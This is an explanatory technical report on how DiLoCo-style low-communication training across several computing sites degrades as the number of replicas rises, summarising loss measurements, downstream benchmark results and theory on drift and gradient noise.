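# How low-communication training degrades as the number of sites rises

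## How one model is trained at several sites that rarely communicate

Low-communication training is a family of methods for training one AI model at several computing sites that exchange information only once every tens or hundreds of training steps. A site is one computing facility, with fast links inside it and slow links to other facilities. Standard training exchanges information at every step, so it works well only when all the chips are close together. Low-communication methods let a developer pool chips in different cities or countries. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced the version that most later work builds on in *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication.

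However, the finished model usually gets worse as a developer divides a fixed amount of training among more sites. How much worse matters to anyone whose chips are spread across many places. It also matters for a facility size cap, a rule that limits how much AI computing power one facility may hold, because developers under such a rule would have to pool many smaller facilities to train a large model.

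### The parts of a training run

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss measures how bad the predictions are, and it is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that followed. Researchers judge a finished model by its evaluation loss, which is the loss on text left out of training. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 15 corresponds to a loss of about 2.71.

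The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving every weight slightly in the direction opposite its entry's sign lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the training text would take far too long, so each training step uses a sample of the text, called a batch. The batch's gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the text, and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size.

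An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. AdamW therefore changes a weight less, relative to its gradient, when the weight's gradients are large or erratic. The running averages are the optimizer's state, and they take up twice as much memory as the weights.

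The token budget is the total number of tokens a run processes. Dividing it by the batch size gives the number of steps, so doubling the batch size halves the number of steps if the budget is fixed.

### Data-parallel training and its links

The default way to spread this work over many machines is data-parallel training. Every machine holds a copy of the same weights. At each step, the machines split the batch, each computes a gradient on its share, and they average the gradients. Each machine then updates its weights with that average, using the same optimizer, so the copies stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) call data-parallel training the gold standard in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, and researchers use it as the baseline for other methods.

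The machines must communicate to average their gradients. A gradient has one entry for each of the model's parameters. At two bytes per entry, the gradient of a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, and a link that carries 10 gigabits per second needs 16 seconds to send it once. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation for one step of such a model at 0.8 seconds, so the chips would be idle about 95% of the time.

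In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, data-parallel training of that model needs about 105 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips busy half the time. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, put the bandwidth needed to keep them busy 95% of the time at 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters.

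### From local SGD to DiLoCo

One remedy is to average less often. In local SGD, the predecessor of DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without communicating, then the sites average their weights and start again from the average. Each copy is called a replica (many papers say "worker"), and M is the number of replicas (some papers write R or K). Each local step is an inner step, and the synchronization interval H is the number of inner steps between two exchanges. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds one replica, and its chips use ordinary data-parallel training over their fast internal links.

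The idea reached deep learning through federated learning, which trains a model on data that has to stay on people's own devices. Douillard and colleagues trace it to a 2017 paper by McMahan and colleagues on training across mobile phones, though Charles and colleagues also cite a forerunner from 1993. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) divides the method into a local optimization process, a way of aggregating the results, and an outer optimizer that produces a new model from the aggregate. In the original form, the new model is simply the average of the local results. DiLoCo's outer optimizer does more than take this average, and its inner steps use AdamW rather than SGD. Douillard and colleagues also settled on synchronizing every 500 steps, whereas most earlier work synchronized at least every 20.

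θₜ denotes the shared weights at the start of round t, and B denotes the global batch, the number of tokens all replicas together process in one inner step. One round of DiLoCo runs as follows.

1. Every replica m copies the shared weights: wₘ ← θₜ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps. At every step it draws a local batch of B/M tokens from its own portion of the data, computes the gradient gₘ at its current weights, and updates: (wₘ, sₘ) ← InnerOpt(wₘ, gₘ, sₘ). Here sₘ is the state of that replica's own optimizer.
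3. Each replica subtracts its final weights from its starting weights: Δₘ = θₜ − wₘ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient.
4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (1/M) Σₘ Δₘ. Nothing else crosses the slow links during the round.
5. The outer optimizer updates a momentum buffer u and then the shared weights: uₜ = μuₜ₋₁ + Δ, and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(μuₜ + Δ).

In the last step, η is the outer learning rate, μ is the outer momentum, and the buffer starts at zero. Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) write the outer step this way in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients*, using the same form of Nesterov momentum as the software libraries PyTorch and JAX.

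The pseudo-gradient is the old weights minus the new ones. Subtracting in this order makes it point uphill, as a gradient does, so the outer optimizer can subtract it. But Charles and colleagues note that the averaged pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so results proved for ordinary gradients do not automatically carry over.

Setting η = 1 and μ = 0 recovers the older method. The outer step becomes θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (1/M) Σₘ (θₜ − wₘ), which simplifies to (1/M) Σₘ wₘ, the plain average of the replicas' weights.

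The momentum buffer adds up past pseudo-gradients and multiplies each old one by μ every round. With the values Douillard and colleagues used, η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, the first round moves the shared model by 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times the replicas' average displacement. If every later round produced the same pseudo-gradient Δ, the buffer would grow towards 10Δ and the movement per round towards 7Δ. Movements that reverse from one round to the next largely cancel. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain SGD and Adam (from which AdamW derives) as the outer optimizer. Both did worse, and Adam was unstable.

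Each replica keeps its own AdamW state from round to round and never sends it, so the running averages in that state reflect only the text that the replica has seen, in batches of size B/M. Douillard and colleagues found that sharing the state tripled the data to transmit and brought no significant improvement. The method also needs memory for the shared weights and the momentum buffer. In 2025, Douillard and colleagues counted five stored numbers per weight, compared with three for data-parallel training, which is two-thirds more memory.

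Each exchange sends as much data as one exchange in data-parallel training, but exchanges happen H times less often. At H = 500, sites exchange data every few minutes, compared with every few hundred milliseconds in standard training. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, the 10-billion-parameter run needs 105 gigabits per second of bandwidth to stay busy half the time, and setting H = 100 reduces this to 1.4.

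At H = 1, DiLoCo is equivalent to data-parallel training if the inner optimizer is SGD and the outer step is plain averaging, because averaging the replicas' steps gives the same result as taking one step along the averaged gradient. This equivalence does not hold with AdamW. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* that an adaptive optimizer transforms each gradient nonlinearly before the averaging.

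On AdamW's first step, for example, its ratio reduces to the sign of the gradient. Suppose two replicas compute gradients of +3 and −1 for the same weight. Data-parallel training averages them to +1 and moves the weight down by one full step. Two separate AdamW optimizers each move it one full step, but in opposite directions, so the average movement is zero. Some of the difference from data-parallel training therefore arises before the replicas drift apart.

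### How the batch shrinks as replicas are added

The quantity to watch is B/M. Belilovsky and colleagues train a model of 178 million parameters with a global batch of 524,288 tokens, which is 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. The token budget of about 3.55 billion gives 6,775 steps, whatever the number of replicas. With H = 30 the replicas synchronize about 226 times, where data-parallel training would do so 6,775 times. Each replica's share of the work falls like this:

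| Replicas (M) | Sequences per replica per step | Tokens per replica per step | Tokens per replica over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 524,288 | 3.55 billion |
| 8 | 32 | 65,536 | 444 million |
| 16 | 16 | 32,768 | 222 million |
| 64 | 4 | 8,192 | 55.5 million |
| 128 | 2 | 4,096 | 27.8 million |

Horoi and colleagues ran a model of the same size at 128 replicas, so each replica trained on two sequences at a time. At 256 replicas, each would get one sequence, and adding more replicas would require a larger global batch or shorter sequences. Since the variance of a gradient is inversely proportional to batch size, each replica's gradient at M = 64 has 64 times the variance of the data-parallel gradient, and the replica takes H steps with such gradients before any averaging.

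Larger models generally train with larger batches, so there are more sequences to divide among the replicas. Belilovsky and colleagues train their 512-million-parameter model with a global batch of 2,097,152 tokens, or 1,024 sequences. With 64 replicas, each gets 16 sequences, four times as many as for the smaller model.

### Two ways of adding replicas

Papers on DiLoCo add replicas in two different ways, and their results can look contradictory until one separates them.

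In the 2023 paper, Douillard and colleagues held the number of steps and the batch size per replica constant, so each added replica increased the total computing power and data used. They trained a model of 150 million parameters conventionally for 24,000 steps and then with DiLoCo for 64,000 more. With the text divided at random among the replicas, perplexity fell from 16.23 for a single conventional run to 15.08 with eight replicas and 14.95 with 64. The first eightfold increase lowered the loss by about 0.074, and the second by only about 0.009.

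The paper's main result, that eight replicas do as well as fully synchronous training, comes from this setup. DiLoCo beat a data-parallel run with eight times the batch size, which reached a perplexity of 15.30. But a single model trained for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 with the same total compute and data, though it took eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues say the method gives up some compute and data efficiency in exchange for speed.

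Later studies mostly hold the token budget constant. For a given model size, this also fixes the compute, so adding replicas only divides the same work into smaller parts. In this setup, the final loss usually rises with M. Charles and colleagues match model size and token budget in every comparison but tune the global batch size separately for each M. Horoi and colleagues and Belilovsky and colleagues hold the global batch size constant too, as does *LACCO* (2026) in its runs with 2 to 16 replicas.

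*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) finds the same split in a theoretical model, a simplified DiLoCo with SGD in both the inner and outer loops, applied to linear regression. If each of the M replicas keeps its batch size as M rises, the noise term shrinks in proportion to 1/M and extra replicas always help. If the total batch size stays constant, the noise grows with M at the same learning rates. Agarwala calls the second case more relevant in practice.

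Keeping the local batch constant does not by itself guarantee a better model. The gains in the 2023 experiment also depended on a constant number of steps, which made total data rise with M. Under a fixed token budget, a global batch that grows with M leaves fewer steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) ran 16 replicas with a global batch of 512, which halved the local batch from its 8-replica runs, and with one of 1,024, which kept the local batch the same. Perplexity was somewhat worse with the larger global batch.

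The comparison that matters for site count and size caps is the one at a fixed token budget. Under a cap, a developer with 10,000 chips might have to place 1,250 at each of eight sites, but it would still have 10,000 in total. Each site would process an eighth of the batch with an eighth of the chips, so an inner step would take about as long as before. The split would change how often the chips exchange updates, and therefore how good the final model is.

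Two measures describe the degradation. The loss gap is how much higher, in percent, the split run's final evaluation loss is than that of a data-parallel run with the same model size and number of tokens. The extra-compute factor is how many times as much compute the split run needs to reach the data-parallel run's loss.

### Why one replica is not the baseline

DiLoCo with M = 1 has only one replica, but it is still a different algorithm from data-parallel training because every H steps it forms a pseudo-gradient and applies an outer step with Nesterov momentum. Charles and colleagues describe it as a variant of Lookahead, a 2019 optimizer that takes several ordinary steps and then moves the weights only part of the way from the old position to the new one.

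The outer step helps even with a single site (M = 1). Charles and colleagues found a lower loss for M = 1 than for data-parallel training at every model size they tried. Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs*, report that the single-site version reached AdamW's final loss in up to 6.32% fewer steps on a model of 160 million parameters. Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, attribute the gain mainly to applying Nesterov momentum to the pseudo-gradient, which does not require distributing the work.

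In a DiLoCo run at several sites, the outer step therefore improves the model while splitting the training makes it worse, and a comparison with data-parallel training shows only the net effect. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model of Charles and colleagues, the loss at M = 8 is 1.1% above that of the data-parallel run but 1.5% above that of DiLoCo with M = 1. A developer with one large site could also use the outer step, without any communication between sites. The usual published figures compare loss with plain data-parallel training, so they somewhat understate the harm from splitting.

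## Measured loss as the number of replicas rises from 1 to 128

With a fixed token budget, standard DiLoCo (AdamW as the inner optimizer, Nesterov momentum as the outer one) raises loss very little at two replicas. At eight replicas the increase is between 1.1% and 2.4% for models of 178 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and at 128 replicas it reaches 16.5% for the 178-million-parameter model. These figures come from studies by Charles and colleagues at Google and by Horoi and colleagues at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Earlier researchers also varied the number of replicas, but they gave each new replica its own chips and data, which hides how much splitting a fixed budget raises loss.

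### Early experiments

In their 2023 experiment, Douillard and colleagues divided the text at random and also tried giving each replica a different cluster of similar passages. With clustered text, perplexity fell from 16.23 for one replica to 15.18 for four, 15.02 for eight and 14.91 for 16. It then rose slightly to 14.96 for 64, although 64 replicas used four times as much compute and data as 16.

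To separate the benefit of the extra text from the harm of splitting, researchers need a data-parallel run on the same amount of text at each replica count. Douillard and colleagues had one only for eight replicas. That baseline was also weak because it used batches of about 4.2 million tokens for a 150-million-parameter model, eight times the batch size that Horoi and colleagues later used for a model of similar size. Charles and colleagues found that data-parallel training gets worse quickly as the batch grows past its best size, while DiLoCo tolerates large batches much better.

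Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, repeated the experiment at the company Prime Intellect, starting from random weights instead of a partly trained model. After 88,000 steps, eight replicas reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 13.68 for data-parallel training with the same compute. The difference in loss is only about 0.1%, but by then the eight replicas had processed about 369 billion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, compared with the 20 per parameter used by Charles and colleagues and by Horoi and colleagues.

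The gap was much larger earlier in training. Jaghouar and colleagues report that at 44,000 steps the eight-replica model was significantly worse than a data-parallel model trained with the same total compute, and that four replicas would have been more efficient. They concluded that adding replicas does not speed up the first phase of training the way adding machines to a data-parallel run does.

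Jaghouar and colleagues also compared several replica counts directly, synchronizing every 50 steps. More replicas gave a better model for the same number of steps per replica, but for the same total compute, runs with several replicas were at first less efficient than a single machine. They did not have the compute to continue these runs to 88,000 steps, so the comparison covers only the period in which DiLoCo is furthest behind and does not show the loss gap of a finished model.

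Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with four replicas. It reached a perplexity of 10.76 when the replicas synchronized every 125 steps and 11.14 when they synchronized every 500, compared with 10.52 for data-parallel training with equal compute. The loss was therefore 1.0% and 2.4% higher than with data-parallel training. They did not train this model with other numbers of replicas, so these runs can't be used to measure how the gap grows as replicas are added.

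### One to eight replicas

Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes with data-parallel training and with DiLoCo using M = 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas. The DiLoCo runs synchronized every 30 steps. They trained nearly all the models on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to give about the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The training text was C4, a collection of web pages, and they measured evaluation loss on a held-out part of it.

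The best settings depend on the number of replicas, M, so using the same settings throughout could favour some values of M. Charles and colleagues therefore tuned the settings separately for each model size and each M. They varied the inner learning rate by factors of √2, the global batch size by factors of two, and the outer learning rate over five values from 0.2 to 1.0. If the best learning rate or batch size lay at the edge of the range, they widened the range. They ran the same search over learning rate and batch size for the data-parallel baseline. The table gives the lowest losses they found for two of the models, one with 550 million parameters trained on 11 billion tokens and the other with 2.4 billion parameters trained on 48 billion tokens.

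| Training method | Loss, 550M | Loss gap, 550M | Loss, 2.4B | Loss gap, 2.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 2.653 | | 2.326 | |
| DiLoCo, M = 1 | 2.645 | −0.3% | 2.317 | −0.4% |
| DiLoCo, M = 2 | 2.657 | +0.2% | 2.323 | −0.1% |
| DiLoCo, M = 4 | 2.673 | +0.7% | 2.332 | +0.3% |
| DiLoCo, M = 8 | 2.698 | +1.7% | 2.351 | +1.1% |

At 2.4 billion parameters, two replicas did slightly better than data-parallel training because the outer step helped more than splitting hurt, but with four replicas the harm from splitting was larger. Loss rises with the number of replicas for both models. The larger model degrades less at each replica count, a trend that holds across all the model sizes Charles and colleagues tried.

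The search over batch sizes helped the runs with more replicas. Charles and colleagues found that the best global batch size grows roughly in proportion to M^0.34, where M is the number of replicas, so it about doubles between one replica and eight. Each replica's share therefore shrinks by a factor of about four, instead of the factor of eight it would shrink by if the global batch stayed constant. The measured losses are thus for carefully tuned DiLoCo, and a developer who cannot run dozens of trials might do worse. Charles and colleagues also found that the best outer learning rate hardly changes with model size, so a developer can choose it on a small model with less compute.

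### Up to 128 replicas

Horoi and colleagues extended the range from eight replicas to 128. They knew of no earlier study beyond about 20. They also synchronized every 30 steps and used 20 tokens per parameter, but they trained on a different web-text dataset, DCLM, and held the global batch size constant. For the 178-million-parameter model, they searched over the inner learning rate, the outer learning rate and the outer momentum for each M. For the 512-million-parameter model, they kept the outer settings that worked best on the smaller model and searched only over the inner learning rate.

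Data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.881 with the smaller model and 2.633 with the larger one. In the table below, "gap" is the difference from those baselines, and "rise" is the increase over the loss with half as many replicas.

| Replicas (M) | Loss, 178M | Gap | Rise | Loss, 512M | Gap | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 | −0.4% | | 2.630 | −0.1% | |
| 2 | 2.882 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.639 | +0.2% | 0.3% |
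| 4 | 2.911 | +1.0% | 1.0% | 2.653 | +0.8% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 2.950 | +2.4% | 1.3% | 2.675 | +1.6% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 3.005 | +4.3% | 1.9% | 2.706 | +2.8% | 1.2% |
| 32 | 3.077 | +6.8% | 2.4% | 2.767 | +5.1% | 2.3% |
| 64 | 3.195 | +10.9% | 3.8% | 2.863 | +8.7% | 3.5% |
| 128 | 3.355 | +16.5% | 5.0% | | | |

The last row has no figure for the larger model because the chips ran out of memory.

The two studies agree closely up to eight replicas. For models of about 180 million parameters, Charles and colleagues measured a gap of 2.3% at M = 8, and Horoi and colleagues measured 2.4%. For models of just over 500 million parameters, they measured 1.7% and 1.6% respectively. The two groups used different text, software and chips, and only Charles and colleagues tuned the global batch for each M, so the gap at small replica counts does not seem to depend much on a particular laboratory's set-up.

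The 16.5% gap in loss corresponds to a rise in perplexity from 17.8 to 28.6. With 64 replicas, the 512-million-parameter model finished with a loss of 2.863, barely better than the 2.881 that the 178-million-parameter model reached with data-parallel training. Splitting the work 64 ways cancelled nearly all the benefit of using a model almost three times as large and training it on almost three times as much text.

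*LACCO* contains a third set of DiLoCo results, for a model of 134 million parameters trained on the web dataset FineWeb. The synchronization interval was again 30 and the global batch was constant. The loss was 2.941 with two replicas, 2.961 with four, 3.029 with eight and 3.143 with 16. From eight replicas to 16 it rose by 3.8%, twice the rise that Horoi and colleagues measured over the same range. The model was smaller, which makes the loss rise faster, and the researchers did not retune the other settings for each replica count. The losses in the table are probably near the low end of what a developer would get from standard DiLoCo.

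### The rising cost of each doubling

For Horoi and colleagues' smaller model, going from one replica to two raised the loss from 2.869 to 2.882, or about 0.5%. Going from eight to 16 raised it by 1.9%, and going from 64 to 128 raised it by 5.0%. For both the smaller and larger models, each doubling raised the loss by more than the one before it.

Charles and colleagues' results show the same pattern over a smaller range of replica counts. Going from one replica to two, from two to four, and from four to eight raised the loss by 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.9% at 550 million parameters, and by 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.8% at 2.4 billion.

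Each added replica raises the loss by less as the number of replicas grows, however. The second replica added 0.013 to the loss of the 178-million-parameter model, while the last 64 added 0.160 together, an average of 0.0025 each. From eight replicas to 128, a 16-fold increase, the extra loss compared with one replica grew sixfold, from 0.081 to 0.486, or roughly in proportion to M^0.65, where M is the number of replicas. Adding one more site to 100 therefore raises the loss only a little, but going from ten sites to 100 raises it far more than going from one to ten.

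This makes it risky to predict results for many replicas from experiments with a few. Charles and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their data, in which N is the number of parameters:

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Under this formula, each doubling of M multiplies the loss by 2^0.0116, a rise of 0.8%. The measured rises start below 0.8% and then exceed it. Extrapolated to 128 replicas, the formula gives a loss 5.8% above that of a single replica, but Horoi and colleagues measured a rise of 16.9% for their smaller model.

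Charles and colleagues also found a better formula. They fitted several formulas to their results, leaving out those for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, and checked how well each one predicted the omitted results. The best was L ≈ A × N^(α + βM) + C, where A, α, β and C are fitted constants. Its average error was a little over half that of the simple formula. But because M now appears in the exponent, each doubling of M raises the loss by roughly twice as much as the previous doubling. In the data of Horoi and colleagues, the increase in loss usually grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.6 from one doubling to the next. The simple formula underestimates the loss at large numbers of replicas, and the better one would probably overestimate it. Charles and colleagues left finding the right formula as an open problem.

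Better tuning might lower the losses at high replica counts. Horoi and colleagues tried outer momentum values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on the smaller model, and 0.9 gave the lowest loss at every replica count from eight upwards, so an even higher value might have done better. Momentum also matters more as replicas are added. Compared with an outer step without momentum, it lowered the loss by 0.018 at one replica and by 0.246 at 128. They used the same outer settings for the larger model without a separate search, which may explain part of the jump in its loss between 16 and 32 replicas.

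Horoi and colleagues also gave the data-parallel baseline a small advantage by tuning its weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, while leaving DiLoCo's fixed. None of this is likely to remove a gap of 16.5%. The larger reductions so far have come from changing the inner optimizer or the way the replicas' updates are combined.

### Whether the loss captures all the damage

All these losses are from the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Two models with similar losses could in principle respond differently to that training.

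Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, tested this with nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source program for taking a chatbot through every stage of training. They pretrained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight replicas, one per chip. They then trained it on conversations and practice questions (mid-training), and then on examples of good answers (fine-tuning). They compared three versions of the model: one with data-parallel training throughout, one with DiLoCo throughout, and one with DiLoCo for pretraining and data-parallel training afterwards. The two DiLoCo versions synchronized every 100 steps during pretraining.

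The table shows the share of questions that each version answered correctly at the end. ARC-Easy has school science questions, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks.

| Training method | ARC-Easy | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel throughout | 43.6% | 33.0% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| DiLoCo throughout | 24.0% | 24.7% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
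| DiLoCo, then data-parallel | 24.7% | 24.5% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

ARC-Easy and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, usually with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Both versions pretrained with DiLoCo scored no better than that. Returning to data-parallel training after pretraining did not help, and Acker and colleagues concluded that DiLoCo had done lasting damage. They hypothesize that the replicas' internal representations of language drift apart between synchronizations, and that averaging the replicas gives a model that still predicts text well but adapts badly to new tasks. They did not measure the representations.

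The DiLoCo model finished pretraining with a loss about 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the data-parallel model's, although they call its loss "competitive" in their summary. Charles and colleagues measured a difference of 0.045 with the same number of replicas and about the same model size. A difference of 0.15 to 0.20 falls between those Horoi and colleagues measured for 32 and 64 replicas at 512 million parameters. Before any later training, the DiLoCo model also had a lower combined score on benchmark tasks, at 0.179 compared with 0.207 for the data-parallel model.

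Poor settings may explain much of this. Acker and colleagues took theirs from Charles and colleagues, who had used AdamW alone as the inner optimizer. Nanochat combines AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, which those settings may not suit, and Acker and colleagues do not report a search for better ones. A fairer test of lasting damage would compare the DiLoCo model with a data-parallel model that had the same loss, such as one stopped earlier in training. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a model with a clearly worse pretraining loss went on to do badly, but not whether DiLoCo causes harm beyond what the loss measures.

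*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, found no such collapse in a larger experiment. The team trained models of 5 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, then gave each the same further training, using a light version of the recipe for Google's Gemma 4 models. Like Acker and colleagues, the team used eight replicas. Its method is based on DiLoCo but does not wait for slow or broken replicas and combines the replicas' updates differently. The team also ran a version with simulated hardware failures. In the table, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GMMLU tests knowledge in many languages.

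| Pretraining method | MMLU-Pro | GMMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

The two Decoupled DiLoCo models scored about the same as the data-parallel model on GMMLU and HumanEval and higher on GSM8K, but each scored about three points lower on MMLU-Pro. Their GSM8K scores differ from each other by almost seven points, which suggests that a single score on that test is not very reliable.

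To explain the contrast with the nanochat study, the team pointed out that the model of Acker and colleagues was already worse at the end of pretraining, and argued that later training does not close such a gap. That would explain both results, since a model would keep up after pretraining only if it had matched data-parallel training by then. The team is not neutral, since its leaders include Arthur Douillard and Zachary Charles, who led the original DiLoCo paper and the 2025 study of replica counts. But its models were about nine times as large as the nanochat model, and their average pretraining score on text tasks was close to that of data-parallel training (69.8 compared with 70.1).

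The long training run probably helped. One trillion tokens is 200 per parameter, ten times the ratio in the studies by Charles and colleagues and by Horoi and colleagues. In a separate test with a 2-billion-parameter model and eight replicas, the Decoupled DiLoCo team found an average text score of 54.4 after 26 billion tokens, compared with 55.1 for data-parallel training. After 1.3 trillion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly ahead, at 64.9 compared with 64.5.

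The team also varied the number of replicas for the 2-billion-parameter model at 26 billion tokens, without further training. The average text score was 55.1 with two replicas, 55.9 with four, 54.4 with eight and 54.5 with 16. For the same replica counts, the average score on tasks involving images was 36.8, 36.8, 37.6 and 33.6. The team describes performance as unchanged up to eight replicas and slightly worse at 16. These averages move by a point or so without a clear pattern, so a 1% or 2% change in loss can easily go undetected. Task scores would be more informative at 32 replicas and above, where the loss gap is several times larger, but Horoi and colleagues reported only the loss for those runs.

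## Why averaging more replicas gives a worse update

If the replicas always computed their gradients at the same weights and used plain SGD, averaging would make up for their smaller batches, and the averaged update would equal the data-parallel update for any M. At each step, M replicas together process as much text as one data-parallel run, and the average of their independent gradients has the same variance as one gradient computed on all that text.

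DiLoCo departs from this ideal in three ways:

- Drift: over the H steps of a round, the replicas move apart, so they compute their gradients at different weights.
- Noise: each replica's gradient has M times the variance of the full-batch gradient, and the error from one step affects the next before any averaging takes place.
- Nonlinearity: AdamW transforms each replica's gradients before the averaging, and an average of transformed gradients differs from a transformed average.

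Most of the theory of local SGD concerns drift, but in experiments from 2026, much of the extra loss appears even when the replicas cannot drift apart.

### Drift between synchronizations

Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved how fast local SGD converges by following the average of the replicas' weights at every step, even between synchronizations, when no machine computes it. Each step updates this average with the mean of the replicas' gradients, as in data-parallel training, except that each replica computes its gradient at its own weights. The resulting error depends on how far the replicas are from their average, and Stich showed that their mean squared distance from it is at most 4γ²G²H², where γ is the inner learning rate and G² bounds the mean squared size of a gradient.

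A distance proportional to H is what one would get if the replicas walked straight away from each other. Replicas that draw on the same pool of text differ only through sampling noise, so they separate more like random walks, whose typical distance grows with √H. Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2020), in *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?*, used this to prove a tighter bound. It applies to plain SGD on convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped valley. After T inner steps, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times

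λD²/T + σD/√(MT) + (λσ²D⁴H)^(1/3) / T^(2/3)

Here λ is the largest curvature of the loss, D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and σ² is the variance of one replica's gradient.

The first term reflects the distance the weights have to travel, and it shrinks as the number of steps grows. The second is the sampling noise left after averaging over M replicas. These two terms make up the guarantee for data-parallel SGD with the same number of steps. The third term is the extra error from drift, and it grows with H.

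If σ² stays constant, M appears only in the second term, and adding replicas helps. At a fixed global batch, however, σ² equals Ms², where s² is the variance of the full-batch gradient. The bound then becomes

λD²/T + sD/√T + (λs²D⁴MH)^(1/3) / T^(2/3)

Averaging no longer reduces the second term, because it only cancels the extra noise from the smaller batches. The drift term now grows with the product of M and H, and multiplying either by eight doubles it.

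An upper bound alone does not prove that the error grows. Woodworth and colleagues also constructed a loss function on which local SGD with any fixed learning rate has an error of at least a constant times (λσ²D⁴)^(1/3) / T^(2/3) when H is at least 2. With σ² = Ms², this lower bound also grows with the cube root of M.

An example with one weight shows why averaging doesn't remove the error. The loss is x² + max(x, 0)², which has its minimum at x = 0 and is twice as steep on the right as on the left. Sampling noise adds +1 or −1 to each gradient with equal probability, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one step from the minimum, half of the replicas are at +0.1 and half at −0.1. After the second step, the right-hand group averages 0.06 and the left-hand group averages −0.08, because the slope is steeper on the right. The average over all replicas is then −0.01, even with infinitely many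 of them. Data-parallel training with infinitely many machines would stay at zero, because the noise cancels before the weights move. Doubling the noise per replica doubles the shift to −0.02.

The shift occurs because curvature differs between the two sides. On a quadratic loss, which has the same curvature everywhere, the two groups would return at the same rate. Woodworth and colleagues proved that on quadratic losses local SGD has the same worst-case guarantee as data-parallel SGD with T steps. Their proof covers optimizers whose update is a fixed linear function of the gradients, so it excludes adaptive optimizers such as AdamW.

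They also trained a small classifier on 50,000 artificial data points. When they tuned the learning rate for each case, adding machines did not significantly change the error of local SGD, as one would expect from a shift that averaging cannot remove.

Drift can also come from differences in the data. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) studies federated learning, where each participant, such as a phone or hospital, has its own kind of data. Each participant's copy moves towards the weights that are best for its own data, and the average moves towards the mean of these separate optima, which is generally not the optimum for all the data together. The paper calls this client drift and proves that it can slow training even when every gradient is exact, by an amount that depends on how much the participants' gradients differ.

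If a developer divides the text at random, all replicas train on the same kind of text, so the drift caused by differences in their data largely disappears. Even clustering the text by similarity did no visible harm with eight replicas in the original DiLoCo experiments. Sampling noise therefore causes most of the drift that matters for DiLoCo.

### Noise that compounds within a round

Gradient noise can harm training even on a quadratic loss, where the guarantee of Woodworth and colleagues contains no penalty for drift. That guarantee assumes a fixed upper limit on the gradient's variance, but in the linear regression that Agarwala analysed, the noise depends on the current prediction errors. A noisy step increases those errors, which makes the next gradient noisier.

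Agarwala wrote the noise that one round adds as a sum of terms. The kth term covers noise that has entered at k different steps of the round, each time building on the noise already there. At a fixed global batch B, its coefficient is

M^(k−1) × η²γ^(2k) / B^k

where η is the outer learning rate and γ the inner one. Noise that enters k times in batches of size B/M gives a factor of M^k, and averaging over M replicas at the end of the round removes only one factor of M.

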